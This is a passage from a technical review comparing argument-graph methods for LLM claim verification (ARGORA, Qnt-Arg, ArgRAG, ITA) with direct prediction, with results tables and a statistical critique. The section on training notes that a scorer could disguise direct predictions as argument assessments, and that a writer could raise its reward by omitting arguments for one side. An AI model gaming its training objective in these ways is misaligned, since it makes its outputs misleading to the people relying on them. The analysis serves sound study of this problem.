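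*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts direct answers into its argument graphs by design. Three instances of GPT-4o mini act as experts and answer a multiple-choice question, and each answer becomes the root of its own graph. An orchestrating model scores the answers and the arguments, and the system picks the answer with the highest final strength. The orchestrating model also judges the answers again without access to the graphs, and this second judgement can override an uncertain result.

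With DF-QuAD, this system beat the best of four prompting baselines by 1.6 to 5.6 points on four of seven benchmarks, tied on one, and fell less than a point short on the other two. The largest gain was on TruthfulQA, the source of TruthfulClaim, where it scored 88.2 percent and the best baseline scored 82.6. The override changed accuracy by at most half a point.

These results are among the better ones for untrained arguments. When the experts disagreed, the arguments changed the initially top-scored answer from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong on six of the seven benchmarks. However, the baselines were modest. Two of them take a majority vote over three runs, which helps mainly when the runs differ, but Jin and colleagues ran everything at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word. Three short answers also take much less computation than a discussion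 among three experts in which every argument is scored.

### Predicting the outcome of debates

The most detailed recent study is by Han and colleagues, from November 2026. They used six datasets of debates and discussions, including online debates, United States Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The system reads the full text, with any mention of the result removed, and judges a claim about the outcome, such as "the petitioner wins". This differs from checking a fact from memory because the arguments are already in the input.

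DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments. Perplexity Decider, a model that scores a fixed set of answers instead of generating text, supplied a second direct prediction. The figures cover all 2,186 claims.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| ArgLLM, one layer | 65.69% |
| DeepSeek, direct answer | 74.38% |
| DeepSeek, chain-of-thought | 75.62% |
| DeepSeek, majority of five answers | 76.44% |
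| Perplexity Decider, direct answer | 76.99% |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 78.32% |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 78.41% |

With a neutral starting score for the claim, ArgLLM is at best almost nine points behind the direct answer. The redesigned pipeline, Qnt-Arg, makes three changes. It gives each selected speaker in the debate an agent that argues from that speaker's point of view. It scores each argument separately from the argument's link to its target. It also uses Perplexity Decider's direct prediction as the claim's starting score.

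The published variants show the effect of adding these changes one at a time to the two-layer ArgLLM. The speakers' arguments raise accuracy from 64.64 to 72.37 percent, and scoring the links separately raises it to 74.75. Perplexity Decider's direct prediction adds 3.66 points if it is included last, or 4.35 if it is included before the separate link scores. The direct prediction therefore accounts for between a quarter and a third of the 13.8 points that Qnt-Arg recovers, and better arguments and scoring account for the rest.

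Without any direct answer in the graph, Qnt-Arg scores 0.37 points higher than DeepSeek answering directly, which is the most encouraging result so far for the arguments themselves. A well-designed untrained pipeline can therefore match direct prompting on this task. Much of that accuracy comes from choosing whose arguments to include. Just counting how many speaker agents support or oppose the claim gets 71.82 percent, within about half a point of the graph with a neutral claim and joint scores.

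The pipeline clearly beats direct answering only when it uses the other model's opinion. When the starting score is DeepSeek's own direct answer, accuracy is 75.30 percent, less than a point above that answer alone and below a majority vote of five. The larger gain appears only with Perplexity Decider. Han and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' direct-answer scores without any arguments. They report that the result was below 78.41 percent but don't say by how much.

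Three of these studies report accuracy for a graph whose claim starts with a neutral score, the same kind of graph with a model's direct answer as the starting score, and that model's direct answer alone. The table averages accuracy over their datasets for the two graph methods and gives overall accuracy for the direct answer.

| Study | Arguments only | Arguments and direct answer | Direct answer only |
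|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and colleagues, 2024, one layer | 61.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Ng and colleagues, one layer | 66.3% | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| Han and colleagues, two layers | 74.8% | 78.4% | 77.0% |

Adding the direct answer to the arguments gains 4 to 12 points. Adding the arguments to the direct answer changes accuracy by between −0.2 and +1.4 points. (For Ng and colleagues, the last column is GPT-4o mini's better prompting result on each dataset, which is close to its rating of the claim but not identical.)

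In the study by Han and colleagues, Qnt-Arg's 1.4-point lead over Perplexity Decider amounts to 31 more correct answers, and the percentages imply that 22 of these came from the Supreme Court cases. On those cases, a majority vote of five DeepSeek answers was more accurate than Qnt-Arg, at 83.6 percent against 81.0.

The arguments helped when the direct prediction was uncertain. Where Perplexity Decider gave one answer a score of at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33, lowering accuracy by 0.63 percentage points. These figures imply that the group contained about 1,270 claims. On the remaining 900 or so, the arguments must have corrected about 39 more answers than they made wrong, a gain of over four points. Keeping the direct answer whenever its score was at least 0.8 would have raised overall accuracy to about 78.8 percent, but the arguments would then have played no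 part in the verdict on more than half of the claims. This rule is also chosen with the results already known.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the formula weighs the same material better than a language model does. One judge read only the text of the arguments and scored 73.92 percent with two layers. Another saw the whole graph, including every score, the link weights and Perplexity Decider's prediction, and scored 75.07 percent. The formula scored 78.41 percent from the same graph. The second judge did worse than the prediction it had been given, so it evidently rejected some correct answers after reading the arguments. On this evidence, the fixed arithmetic does not explain the lost accuracy, since it made better use of the graph than a model's free judgement did.

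### Arguments from retrieved documents

Arguments can also come from documents instead of the model's memory. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) treats each retrieved passage as an argument. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and also marks which passages support or contradict each other. The claim and every passage start with a score of 0.5, and *ArgRAG* then computes the verdict using quadratic energy.

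The ArgRAG paper reports tests of three GPT models on PubHealth, a set of public health claims, and RAGuard, a set of political claims with misleading Reddit posts as evidence. With ten passages per claim, ArgRAG was more accurate than the same model without retrieval in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.2 to 7.9 percentage points. For example, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on PubHealth rose from 83.8 to 89.8 percent.

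Nearly all the other retrieval methods in that comparison did worse than no retrieval. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model reads the passages and then answers, lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on PubHealth to 67.0 percent. ArgRAG therefore succeeded in a setting where reading the evidence in the usual way was harmful and the ability to discard passages was unusually valuable. When the model judges every passage irrelevant, ArgRAG drops the graph and asks the model directly, so some of its accuracy again comes from direct answers.

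Han and colleagues ran ArgRAG with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three other datasets. CONFACT contains questions that web pages answer in conflicting ways, AVeriTeC is used here with two labels, and DeepFact-Bench involves searching the web. The results are for ten retrieved passages.

| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no retrieval | 78.56% | 68.00% | 84.00% |
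| Ordinary retrieval-augmented answer | 78.23% | 78.00% | 83.00% |
| ArgRAG | 68.69% | 62.31% | 79.50% |
| ArgRAG with model scores and link weights | 69.18% | 68.84% | 81.00% |
| Qnt-Arg | 69.51% | 76.38% | 84.00% |
| Qlt-Arg, every claim | 80.33% | 77.89% | 82.00% |
| Qlt-Arg, filtered | 78.40% | 80.50% | 84.00% |

ArgRAG trails ordinary retrieval by 3.5 to 15.7 points and also does worse than using no evidence. The deficit is largest on AVeriTeC, where ordinary retrieval helps most. ArgRAG gives every passage the same base score, so several poor pages can outweigh one reliable correction. Having a model score the passages and links recovers 6.5 points on AVeriTeC but only half a point on CONFACT, so equal scores are at most part of the problem. Zhu and colleagues also tried using the retriever's relevance scores as base scores, but these worked less well than equal scores.

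Qlt-Arg, the second method that Han and colleagues propose, decides which passages to accept instead of computing a strength for the claim. When two passages contradict each other, the one with the higher credibility score attacks the other. A rule called grounded semantics then accepts every passage that nothing attacks, rejects those that an accepted passage attacks, and repeats until nothing changes. The language model receives all the passages with their credibility scores and a list of the accepted ones, and gives the answer itself.

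According to Han and colleagues, the fact-checking method ArgCheck (EMNLP 2026) also uses grounded semantics to select evidence for a model's final judgement. Both methods are therefore forms of direct prediction. Their accuracy is evidence about whether arguments are good input for a model, but not about what happens when a formula decides the verdict.

The arguments help modestly when given to the model as input. In most cases (from 73 percent on CONFACT to 94 percent on DeepFact-Bench), the grounded rule accepts every passage and so adds no new information. Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses Qlt-Arg only when the rule rejects something and ordinary retrieval otherwise. The filtered version beats ordinary retrieval in all six tests with five or ten passages, by 0.17 to 3.08 points. Judging from the reported percentages, AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench have only about 200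 claims each, so a lead of 2.5 points is about five claims. Han and colleagues also added the filter in response to results on these same datasets, so the gains look somewhat better than they would on fresh data.

On CONFACT, where Qlt-Arg does best without the filter, Han and colleagues removed its parts in turn. The model scored 78.23 percent with the passages alone, 78.52 percent with credibility scores added, and 76.72 percent with the list of accepted passages added instead. With both added, it scored 80.33 percent.

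## How the argument writer and the scorer are trained

The pipelines compared so far use whatever arguments and scores a prompted model produces. For inference-time argumentation (ITA), Freedman and colleagues instead train two models from Qwen3-8B, an argument writer and a scorer called the base score model (BSM). Their data has a label for each claim but none for individual arguments, so they train through the DF-QuAD formula, which lets them use the claim labels to improve both the arguments and the scores.

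### What the two models do

The writer is prompted to give short arguments for and against the claim, ideally one sentence each. It can give as many as it judges correct, or answer "N/A" if it has no convincing argument. Unlike the original ArgLLM, ITA doesn't limit the number of arguments, but it has only one layer of them, so they can't rebut each other.

The scorer reads the claim, one argument, and whether that argument supports or attacks the claim. It is prompted for a percentage, much as in the untrained pipelines, but the BSM doesn't write one out. Instead, a small network (the regression head) converts the language model's internal representation of the prompt into a number between 0 and 1. This number changes smoothly as the model's weights change, so training can trace an error in the verdict back to the weights, which isn't possible with a percentage written as text.

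The scorer scores each argument separately, so it cannot detect when two arguments make the same point. ITA's only protection against double counting is the instruction in the writer's prompt to produce "unique" arguments.

ITA fixes the claim's own score at 0.5 instead of having the BSM assign one. This leaves out the model's direct answer, which added 4 to 12 points in the untrained pipelines. The model's knowledge about the claim can therefore affect the verdict only through the arguments and their scores.

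### Training the scorer without labelled arguments

The scorer's training has two phases. In the first, called priming, Freedman and colleagues prompt the untrained Qwen3-8B for a score for each argument, then train the regression head to reproduce these scores while the language model stays frozen. The loss is the squared error, so an output of 0.4 where the prompted score was 0.7 gives a loss of 0.09. Priming gives the head a sensible starting point but adds no information about which claims are true.

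The second phase uses the labels, and training minimizes the squared difference between the claim's final strength and its target (1 for True, 0.5 for Uncertain, 0 for False). Unlike the first phase, it also updates the language model, through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed.

For example, a claim labeled True might have two supporters scored 0.6 and 0.3 and one attacker scored 0.5. The supporting force is 0.72 and the attacking force is 0.5, which gives the claim a final score of 0.61. The target is 1, so the loss is 0.39², or about 0.15. The table shows how this error propagates to each score.

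| Argument | Score | Effect on the claim's strength | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First supporter | 0.6 | 0.35 | +0.066 |
| Second supporter | 0.3 | 0.20 | +0.033 |
| Attacker | 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.098 |

The third column is the derivative of the claim's strength with respect to that score. The last column is this derivative multiplied by twice the error (0.78) and by the slope of the sigmoid at the end of the regression head. A positive signal raises the score. The attacker gets the largest correction because it is the only argument on its side.

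The direction of each correction depends only on the argument's side. When a True claim scores below 1, training raises the score of every supporting argument and lowers the score of every attacking one, regardless of quality.

The scorer can still learn something about argument quality, but only by averaging over many claims. Suppose vague arguments appear equally often on the right and wrong sides, while arguments that cite a specific fact appear more often on the right side. The corrections to the vague arguments' scores then roughly cancel, and the specific arguments' scores rise overall.

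However, the scorer reads the claim along with the argument, so it could reduce the loss more easily by learning to recognise true claims and giving high scores to any argument that supports them. Its scores would then be direct predictions presented as assessments of arguments, and nothing in this loss prevents that.

The scorer learns even less about individual arguments from uncertain claims, because the loss is zero whenever the two sides balance, whether their arguments are strong or weak.

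The loss can also be above zero when the verdict is right. A True claim scored at 0.7 is above the cut-off of 2/3, but its loss is 0.09 and would reach zero only if the supporting force were 1 and the attacking force 0. Training therefore keeps pushing the scores of true and false claims towards the extremes.

### An earlier test of learned base scores

*Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (Gould and Toni, 2025) learned base scores by passing errors back through a gradual semantics slightly before ITA did. It works on tables of data, such as measurements of flowers or tumours. Each training example serves as an argument for its own label, so no model has to write the arguments. Examples support others with the same label and attack those with a different one. The system learns how much each feature counts, which determines the base scores and the strength of the links.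 A new example gets the label whose argument ends up strongest.

Gould and Toni compared this with a simple neural network on four datasets:

| Dataset | Neural network | Learned argument graph |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 99% | 98% |
| Glioma (brain tumours) | 85% | 86% |
| Breast cancer | 98% | 95% |
| Iris (flowers) | 97% | 97% |

A fixed argumentation formula therefore reduced accuracy by at most three points here. The comparison is easy, because the network has no hidden layers and the breast cancer test set has only 114 cases, so three points is three or four patients. These are also the best results Gould and Toni observed. The system often starts by giving every example the same label, and training can get stuck there. It learned with only 16 percent of the starting weights they tried on the breast cancer data and 11 percent on the glioma data.

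Priming may protect ITA from the same problem, since its scorer starts with scores that already differ between arguments. Text is harder in another respect, because ITA has to score sentences that a model has just written, whereas Gould and Toni's arguments are given in advance and are the same for every new example.

### Two extra losses for the scorer

Freedman and colleagues add two optional losses that apply to the argument scores directly, without going through the formula.

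The consistency loss penalises the scorer for giving different scores to the same argument when it is reworded. GPT-5 wrote three rewordings of each of 2,330 arguments, and the loss is the variance of their three scores. If the scores are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the mean is 0.6 and the loss is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.007. A scorer that gave every argument 0.5 would have a consistency loss of zero, so this term is useful only alongside the other loss terms.

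The ranking loss uses sets of four arguments for the same side of a claim, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each argument should score at least 0.1 more than any argument below it, and the loss is the average shortfall over the six pairs. Suppose the scores, in the intended order, are 0.80, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.60. The first two scores are in the right order but only 0.05 apart, so their shortfall is 0.05. The last two are in the wrong order by 0.10, so their shortfall is 0.20. The other four pairs have no shortfall, so the loss is 0.25/6, or about 0.04.

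The ranking loss is the only part of the training that compares arguments on the same side, and it makes the shortcut described above harder. A scorer that gives 0.9 to everything supporting a true claim predicts the label well but incurs a ranking loss of 0.1. GPT-5 wrote each set of four arguments in descending order of quality, and Freedman and colleagues kept a set only if Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the arguments shuffled, put them back in the same order twice. That left 493 sets, 329 attacking and 164 supporting. However, the rankings may well reflect what the two models rate as persuasive as much as what is true.

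### The writer's reward

Text can't be adjusted by a small amount in the way a score can, so the writer learns by reinforcement. For each claim it produces two complete sets of arguments. A scorer that no longer changes, either a trained BSM or the prompted Qwen3-8B, scores them, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength for each set. The reward depends on that strength, v, and on the correct label:

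- True: 100 if v is at least 2/3, otherwise 300v − 100
- False: 100 if v is at most 1/3, otherwise 200 − 300v
- Uncertain: 100 if v is between 1/3 and 2/3, otherwise 200 − 600 × |v − 0.5|

Every correct verdict earns the full 100, and a wrong one earns less the further the strength is from the cut-off.

| Final strength | Verdict | Reward if True | Reward if False | Reward if Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
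| 0 | False | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 0.2 | False | −40 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.5 | Uncertain | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.6 | Uncertain | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.8 | True | 100 | −40 | 20 |
| 1 | True | 100 | −100 | −100 |

If the writer leaves a True claim at 0.5, the verdict is wrong but the writer still earns 50 points. In the direct GRPO version, the model loses 100 points for answering "Uncertain" to the same claim, the same as for answering "False". Over the 1,000 training claims, a writer that left every claim at 0.5 would average about 67 points, while a direct model that always answered "Uncertain" would average about −33.

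The reward depends only on the final strength, so the writer doesn't have to present both sides. For a True claim, one supporter with a score of 0.35 and no attackers gets the same reward as five good supporters that outweigh a fair counter-argument. A writer can increase its reward by leaving out arguments for the side it predicts will lose.

### What remains of the reward with two samples

GRPO uses rewards only relative to the group's average, and the standard version also divides them by the group's standard deviation. With only two samples, this division preserves which reward was higher but removes almost all information about how much higher it was. The reward of 50 therefore may not encourage hedging as much as it appears to.

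Suppose the two sets of arguments for a True claim leave it with strengths of 0.5 and 0.6, which earn rewards of 50 and 80. The average is 65 and the standard deviation is 15, so the rewards normalize to −1 and +1. If the strengths are 0 and 0.5 instead, the rewards are −100 and 50, the average is −25 and the standard deviation is 75, so the rewards again normalize to −1 and +1. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that in any group of two, the better sample gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, while a tie gives both 0. A difference between 0.50 and 0.51, which could easily be noise in the scorer, therefore affects the writer's training as much as a difference between 0 and 1.

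The graded reward's one remaining use in such a pair is to break ties between two wrong answers. For a True claim, strengths of 0.5 and 0.6 both give the wrong verdict, Uncertain. A reward of 100 for right and −100 for wrong would score them equally, but the graded reward is higher for 0.6. Once both strengths are above 2/3, both samples get 100 and the pair no longer trains the writer to raise the strength, whereas the scorer's loss continues to move its output towards 1.

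Dropping the margin can also reverse what the writer learns about hedging. For example, the model might face a large group of claims that it can't tell apart, of which 60 percent are true and 40 percent false. For each claim, it writes a balanced set of arguments that leaves the claim at 0.5 and a lopsided set that raises it to 1. The balanced set always scores 50. The lopsided set scores 100 on true claims and −100 on false ones, an average of 20, so training that uses the margins favours the balanced set. If training uses only which set scored higher, it favours the lopsided set, which scores higher in 60 percent of the comparisons.

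Whether this happened in ITA depends on a setting in the code. Freedman and colleagues write that they used the "standard GRPO loss function", which includes the division, but they don't give the setting. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely used implementation, the division is on by default but can be turned off. According to the documentation, one reason to turn it off is that it may bias training depending on how difficult each question is. Without the division, the two pairs above would give ±15 and ±75, so the size of the margin would affect training.

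Groups of two may be large enough. *It Takes Two* (Wu, 2025) found that GRPO with two samples performed on par with GRPO with sixteen and cut training time by over 70 percent. That saving is useful for ITA because the writer takes by far the longest to train. On three A100 GPUs, the scorer's second phase took 10 to 20 minutes, while training the writer took 11 hours with a BSM supplying the scores and 19 hours with the prompted model.

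### What each version learned from

The training set has 1,000 claims, of which 333 are True, 333 are False and 334 are Uncertain. The True and False claims come from TruthfulClaim, and the Uncertain ones come from Rational Probabilistic Beliefs, an earlier dataset by Freedman and Toni. As with the evaluation set, a model may partly learn to tell the sources apart, and this affects the direct versions too.

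The direct models received more training than the scorer and the argument writer. Fine-tuning on labels used all 1,000 claims and went through them three times, while the BSM had arguments for only 499 of those claims and went through its data once. In reinforcement learning, the direct model sampled twelve answers per claim (four in each of three passes), while the argument writer sampled four (two in each of two passes).

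However, stronger models helped train the argument method. For the 499 claims, Freedman and colleagues generated one set of arguments with Qwen3-8B and another with GPT-5, and trained a separate scorer on each, called BSM-Q and BSM-G. BSM-G therefore learned from a much better writer than Qwen3-8B, which writes all the arguments scored in the tests. BSM-Q is not trained on GPT-5's arguments, but when the two extra losses are used, it also learns from GPT-5's rewordings and rankings.

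Only two of the trained set-ups learn from just the labels and Qwen3-8B's own output, as the direct models do: BSM-Q without the extra losses, and the trained writer with the prompted Qwen3-8B as its scorer.

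## Trained argument models compared with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on labels

Freedman and colleagues tested trained argument models and models trained on labels on two sets of claims that no model had seen in training, the 750 TFU Evaluation Claims and the 1,746 three-way AVeriTeC claims. An untrained Qwen3-8B wrote one set of arguments for the test claims, and all the argument systems used it except those with a trained writer. Differences between scorers that used this set therefore can't come from the arguments.

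The table gives accuracy on TFU and balanced accuracy on AVeriTeC, in percent, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The BSM-Q scorer learned from Qwen3-8B's arguments, and the BSM-G scorer learned from GPT-5's. The extra losses are the ranking and consistency losses.

| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, untrained | 63.5 (59.9–66.8) | 45.4 (42.7–48.3) |
| Direct, SFT | 65.9 (62.4–69.2) | 44.6 (42.1–47.2) |
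| Direct, GRPO | 59.2 (55.6–62.5) | 48.5 (46.1–51.1) |
| Arguments, every score 0.5 | 55.5 (51.9–59.1) | 40.5 (38.2–42.7) |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 58.5 (54.9–62.0) | 40.6 (38.1–43.0) |
| Trained writer, prompted scores | 59.1 (55.5–62.5) | 42.6 (40.1–45.1) |
| BSM-Q | 58.8 (55.2–62.3) | 41.5 (38.8–44.2) |
| BSM-Q, extra losses | 59.0 (55.3–62.6) | 47.1 (44.2–50.1) |
| BSM-G | 67.7 (64.3–71.2) | 46.0 (43.1–48.8) |
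| BSM-G, extra losses | 58.4 (54.8–61.9) | 46.6 (43.8–49.5) |
| Trained writer, BSM-Q with extra losses | 58.1 (54.5–61.6) | 46.8 (43.9–49.8) |
| Trained writer, BSM-G | 66.8 (63.5–70.1) | 45.8 (42.9–48.7) |

Before training, reasoning through arguments performs 5.0 points worse than answering directly on TFU and 4.8 points worse on AVeriTeC. The scores that the untrained model gives its arguments help little. Replacing them all with 0.5, which reduces the graph to a count of arguments, lowers performance by 3.0 points on TFU and only 0.1 on AVeriTeC.

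Priming alone also makes almost no difference. Both scorers stay within half a point of the prompted scores on both tests, so any larger gain must come from the second phase, which uses the claim labels. BSM-G gains the most. It scores 67.7 percent on TFU, the highest of any system, and 46.0 percent on AVeriTeC, where it is slightly above the untrained direct model and below direct GRPO.

### What the confidence intervals allow

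Freedman and colleagues computed the intervals with a bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new test sets of the original size from the test claims, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the accuracy on each. The spread of these accuracies shows how much a result depends on which claims happened to be in the test, but not how much it would change if someone trained the same model again.

On TFU, BSM-G leads SFT by 1.8 points, or 14 claims out of 750. The two intervals overlap for most of their length, but overlap does not rule out a real difference, so the interval for the difference itself is more informative. If the two results were independent, that 95 percent interval would run from roughly −3 to +7 points.

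Both systems answered the same claims, so a more sensitive test can count only the claims that one system got right and the other got wrong. A lead of 14 claims would be significant only if there were at most about 50 such claims. That seems unlikely, because each system makes around 250 errors, and two very different systems would have to make nearly the same ones.

On AVeriTeC, BSM-G trails direct GRPO by 2.5 points, and the same rough calculation gives an interval from −6 to +1. This gap depends on few claims because balanced accuracy weights each class equally, so each of the 222 Uncertain claims counts more than five times as much as each of the 1,190 False ones. BSM-G would close the gap with 17 more correct answers on Uncertain claims or about 89 more on False claims.

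The data don't show that BSM-G is more or less accurate than the best direct model on each test. They also don't show that the two approaches are equally accurate, because the figures are consistent with a five-point loss for BSM-G on AVeriTeC. Reliably detecting a true difference of two points would take several thousand claims, more than either test contains.

The evidence for an improvement over untrained arguments is stronger. BSM-G's interval lies above that of the prompted scores on both tests, though the gap on AVeriTeC is only a tenth of a point.

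The best direct model also differs between the tests: SFT scores highest on TFU and GRPO on AVeriTeC. But a user has to choose one model, and BSM-G looks better against any single direct model than against the best one on each test. It beats SFT by 1.8 points on TFU and 1.4 on AVeriTeC. Against GRPO, it is 8.5 points ahead on TFU and 2.5 behind on AVeriTeC. Freedman and colleagues describe ITA as performing competitively with direct prediction, which is fair for this one scorer.

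### The scorer chosen before the test

BSM-G without the extra losses was selected before testing because it did best among the scorers on a separate validation set of 150 claims that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. Its two test results, 67.7 and 46.0, therefore didn't influence its selection. At this level of accuracy, the margin of error with 150 claims is about eight points either way, so the validation set could barely distinguish most of the scorers, but that noise doesn't inflate the test results.

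Taking the best argument system in the table for each test gives 67.7 and 47.1. The second figure belongs to BSM-Q with the extra losses, which scores only 59.0 on TFU, so no single model achieves both. The highest of many noisy results is also likely to be too high. (The same objection applies to quoting SFT for one test and GRPO for the other, which flatters the direct route.)

A more worrying problem is that the TFU result is isolated. Every argument system without this particular scorer gets between 55 and 60 percent. Training the same kind of scorer on Qwen3-8B's arguments gives 58.8 percent. Keeping GPT-5's arguments but adding the extra losses, which were meant to make the scores more sensible, lowers the result by 9.3 points to 58.4 percent.

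BSM-G scores nearly as high, 66.8, on the trained writer's arguments, so its success doesn't depend on one set of test arguments. But both results come from the same trained scorer, and the intervals don't include variation between training runs. It would take several runs of each recipe to tell whether combining GPT-5's arguments with the plain loss works well or whether this run scored well by chance.

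More of the trained scorers improve on AVeriTeC. Three of the four reach 46 or 47 percent, while BSM-Q without the extra losses stays near the untrained level.

### Training the writer adds little

When the untrained Qwen3-8B scores the arguments, using the trained writer raises accuracy by 0.6 points on TFU (four or five claims) and balanced accuracy by 2.0 points on AVeriTeC. Both gains are within the margin of error.

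Combining the trained writer with a trained scorer gives no further gain. With BSM-G, the trained writer's arguments score 0.9 points lower on TFU than the untrained writer's and 0.2 lower on AVeriTeC. With BSM-Q and the extra losses, the drops are 0.9 and 0.3. All four differences are tiny, but all are drops, even though training the writer took by far the most computing time.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a scorer becomes calibrated to one kind of argument and performs less well when the writer changes. They propose training the scorer and writer together or in alternation. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their best result, because BSM-G learned from GPT-5's arguments and then did best on those of an untrained Qwen3-8B. Switching from GPT-5 to Qwen3-8B probably changes the writer more than a few hours of reinforcement learning does.

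The writer's weak training signal, which came from only two samples per claim, may matter more. The small gains show that this training did little to produce better arguments, not that better arguments are useless.

### Other cut-offs and the other formula

The cut-offs of 1/3 and 2/3 are a convention, so Freedman and colleagues also trained the writer with cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6. This narrows the Uncertain band, so one side needs a lead of only 0.2 for a firm verdict.

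| Trained writer with | Cut-offs | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSM-Q, extra losses | 1/3 and 2/3 | 58.1 | 46.8 |
| BSM-Q, extra losses | 0.4 and 0.6 | 53.8 | 48.5 |
| BSM-G | 1/3 and 2/3 | 66.8 | 45.8 |
| BSM-G | 0.4 and 0.6 | 67.3 | 43.7 |

With the narrower band, BSM-Q rises to 48.5 on AVeriTeC, matching direct GRPO, but falls to 53.8 on TFU, below the baseline that only counts arguments. BSM-G instead falls on AVeriTeC and rises on TFU. Changing the cut-offs can therefore shift a result by two to four points, about as much as the gaps between BSM-G and the best direct models.

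Another experiment used symmetric cut-offs, 0.5 − d and 0.5 + d, with the value of d that classified the most training claims correctly. These cut-offs helped some systems and hurt others, so the conventional cut-offs don't appear to have held back the method as a whole.

Freedman and colleagues also retrained all four scorers with quadratic energy in place of DF-QuAD, and neither formula was consistently better across scorers and tests. This is a little surprising, because a lone argument needs a much higher score to produce a firm verdict under quadratic energy than under DF-QuAD. Presumably a trained scorer can learn to give higher scores when the formula requires them, which a prompted model cannot do.

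### The repeat with Gemma

Freedman and colleagues repeated the scorer experiments with Gemma-4-E4B-it, a smaller open-weight model from Google. Gemma also wrote the test arguments. One pair of scorers was trained on Gemma's arguments and the other pair on GPT-5's.

| System | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, untrained | 52.4 | 44.4 |
| Arguments, every score 0.5 | 40.4 | 37.0 |
| Arguments, prompted scores | 49.2 | 36.4 |
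| Scorer trained on Gemma's arguments | 51.7 | 40.4 |
| The same, extra losses | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| Scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments | 49.1 | 37.0 |
| The same, extra losses | 50.9 | 37.4 |

Training on claim labels helps here too. The best scorer gains 2.5 points over prompted scores on TFU and 4.0 on AVeriTeC, but it still scores 0.7 points below the untrained direct model on TFU and 4.0 below it on AVeriTeC.

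The training recipe that did best with Qwen3-8B does not carry over to Gemma. The scorer that learned from GPT-5's arguments with the plain loss is no better than prompted scoring on TFU and barely better on AVeriTeC. It trails Gemma's direct answers by 3.3 points on TFU and 7.4 on AVeriTeC. The AVeriTeC gap is too large to be chance if Gemma's results vary about as much as Qwen3-8B's. Because the recipe was fixed before the Gemma test, this is the closest thing to an independent check on BSM-G, and it makes the 67.7 percent result harder to rely on.

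The Gemma experiments didn't include a direct model trained on labels, so they can't show how the trained scorer compares with fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. With Qwen3-8B, training changed the direct model's results by anywhere from −4.3 to +3.1 points, a range too inconsistent to estimate the effect on Gemma.

### When both routes learn from the same material

BSM-G learned from the facts and distinctions in GPT-5's arguments, while the direct models had only a label for each claim. Some of BSM-G's accuracy may therefore come from GPT-5's knowledge, which a direct model might have used just as well.

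Removing this help leaves two trained systems, BSM-Q without the extra losses and the trained writer with prompted scores. Of the two, BSM-Q's training data is closer to that of the direct models. In the current version of the study, BSM-Q had arguments for all 1,000 training claims, and only BSM-G was limited to 499.

BSM-Q scores 58.8 on TFU and 41.5 on AVeriTeC, which is 7.1 and 7.0 points below the best direct model on each test. The confidence intervals don't overlap on either test, though on TFU the gap is only 0.1 points. The trained writer with prompted scores does about as badly, at 6.8 and 5.9 points below the best direct models.

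Some of that gap comes from picking the better direct model for each test. On the two tests, BSM-Q scores 7.1 and 3.1 points below the SFT model, 0.4 and 7.0 points below the GRPO model, and 4.7 and 3.9 points below the untrained direct model. On the material that both routes shared, then, the argument route was roughly four or five points less accurate on average.

GPT-5's material seems to have closed the gap. Its arguments raised the plain scorer from 58.8 to 67.7 on TFU and from 41.5 to 46.0 on AVeriTeC. Its rewordings and rankings raised BSM-Q from 41.5 to 47.1 on AVeriTeC but made no difference on TFU.

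Using GPT-5's arguments is legitimate for someone who only wants a good argument system, and generating them for 499 claims costs little. But a natural control would give the direct model the same help, for instance by training it to write GPT-5's arguments before the label, or by adding claims labelled by GPT-5 to its training data. Without that control, BSM-G's tie with the direct models can't show that reasoning through arguments doesn't reduce accuracy.

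The scorer also had technical advantages. All the trained models use LoRA adapters of the same rank, but the direct models have them only in the attention layers, while the scorer also has them in the feed-forward layers and so had more weights to adjust. The scorer also learned from a graded error, in which Uncertain lies halfway between True and False, whereas SFT treats the labels as three unrelated words.

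Training a scorer that reads only the claim, with the same adapters, output network and targets, would separate these advantages from the value of the arguments. This would be the most informative experiment to add, and it would need little compute because the scorer trains quickly.

### How strong the direct models were

Training on labels might also have been able to produce better results than these. Compared with the untrained model, SFT gained 2.4 points on TFU and lost 0.8 on AVeriTeC, while GRPO lost 4.3 points on TFU (about 32 claims) and gained 3.1 on AVeriTeC. Since each method did worse than no training on one of the datasets, the label-trained models may be a weak baseline.

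Such losses are not unusual. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compares four methods for training models to be more factual. Before this training, the model answered 41.6 percent of TruthfulQA questions correctly. After the supervised stage alone, one method had raised this to 43.1 percent, and the other three had lowered it to 40.1, 23.6 and 16.5 percent.

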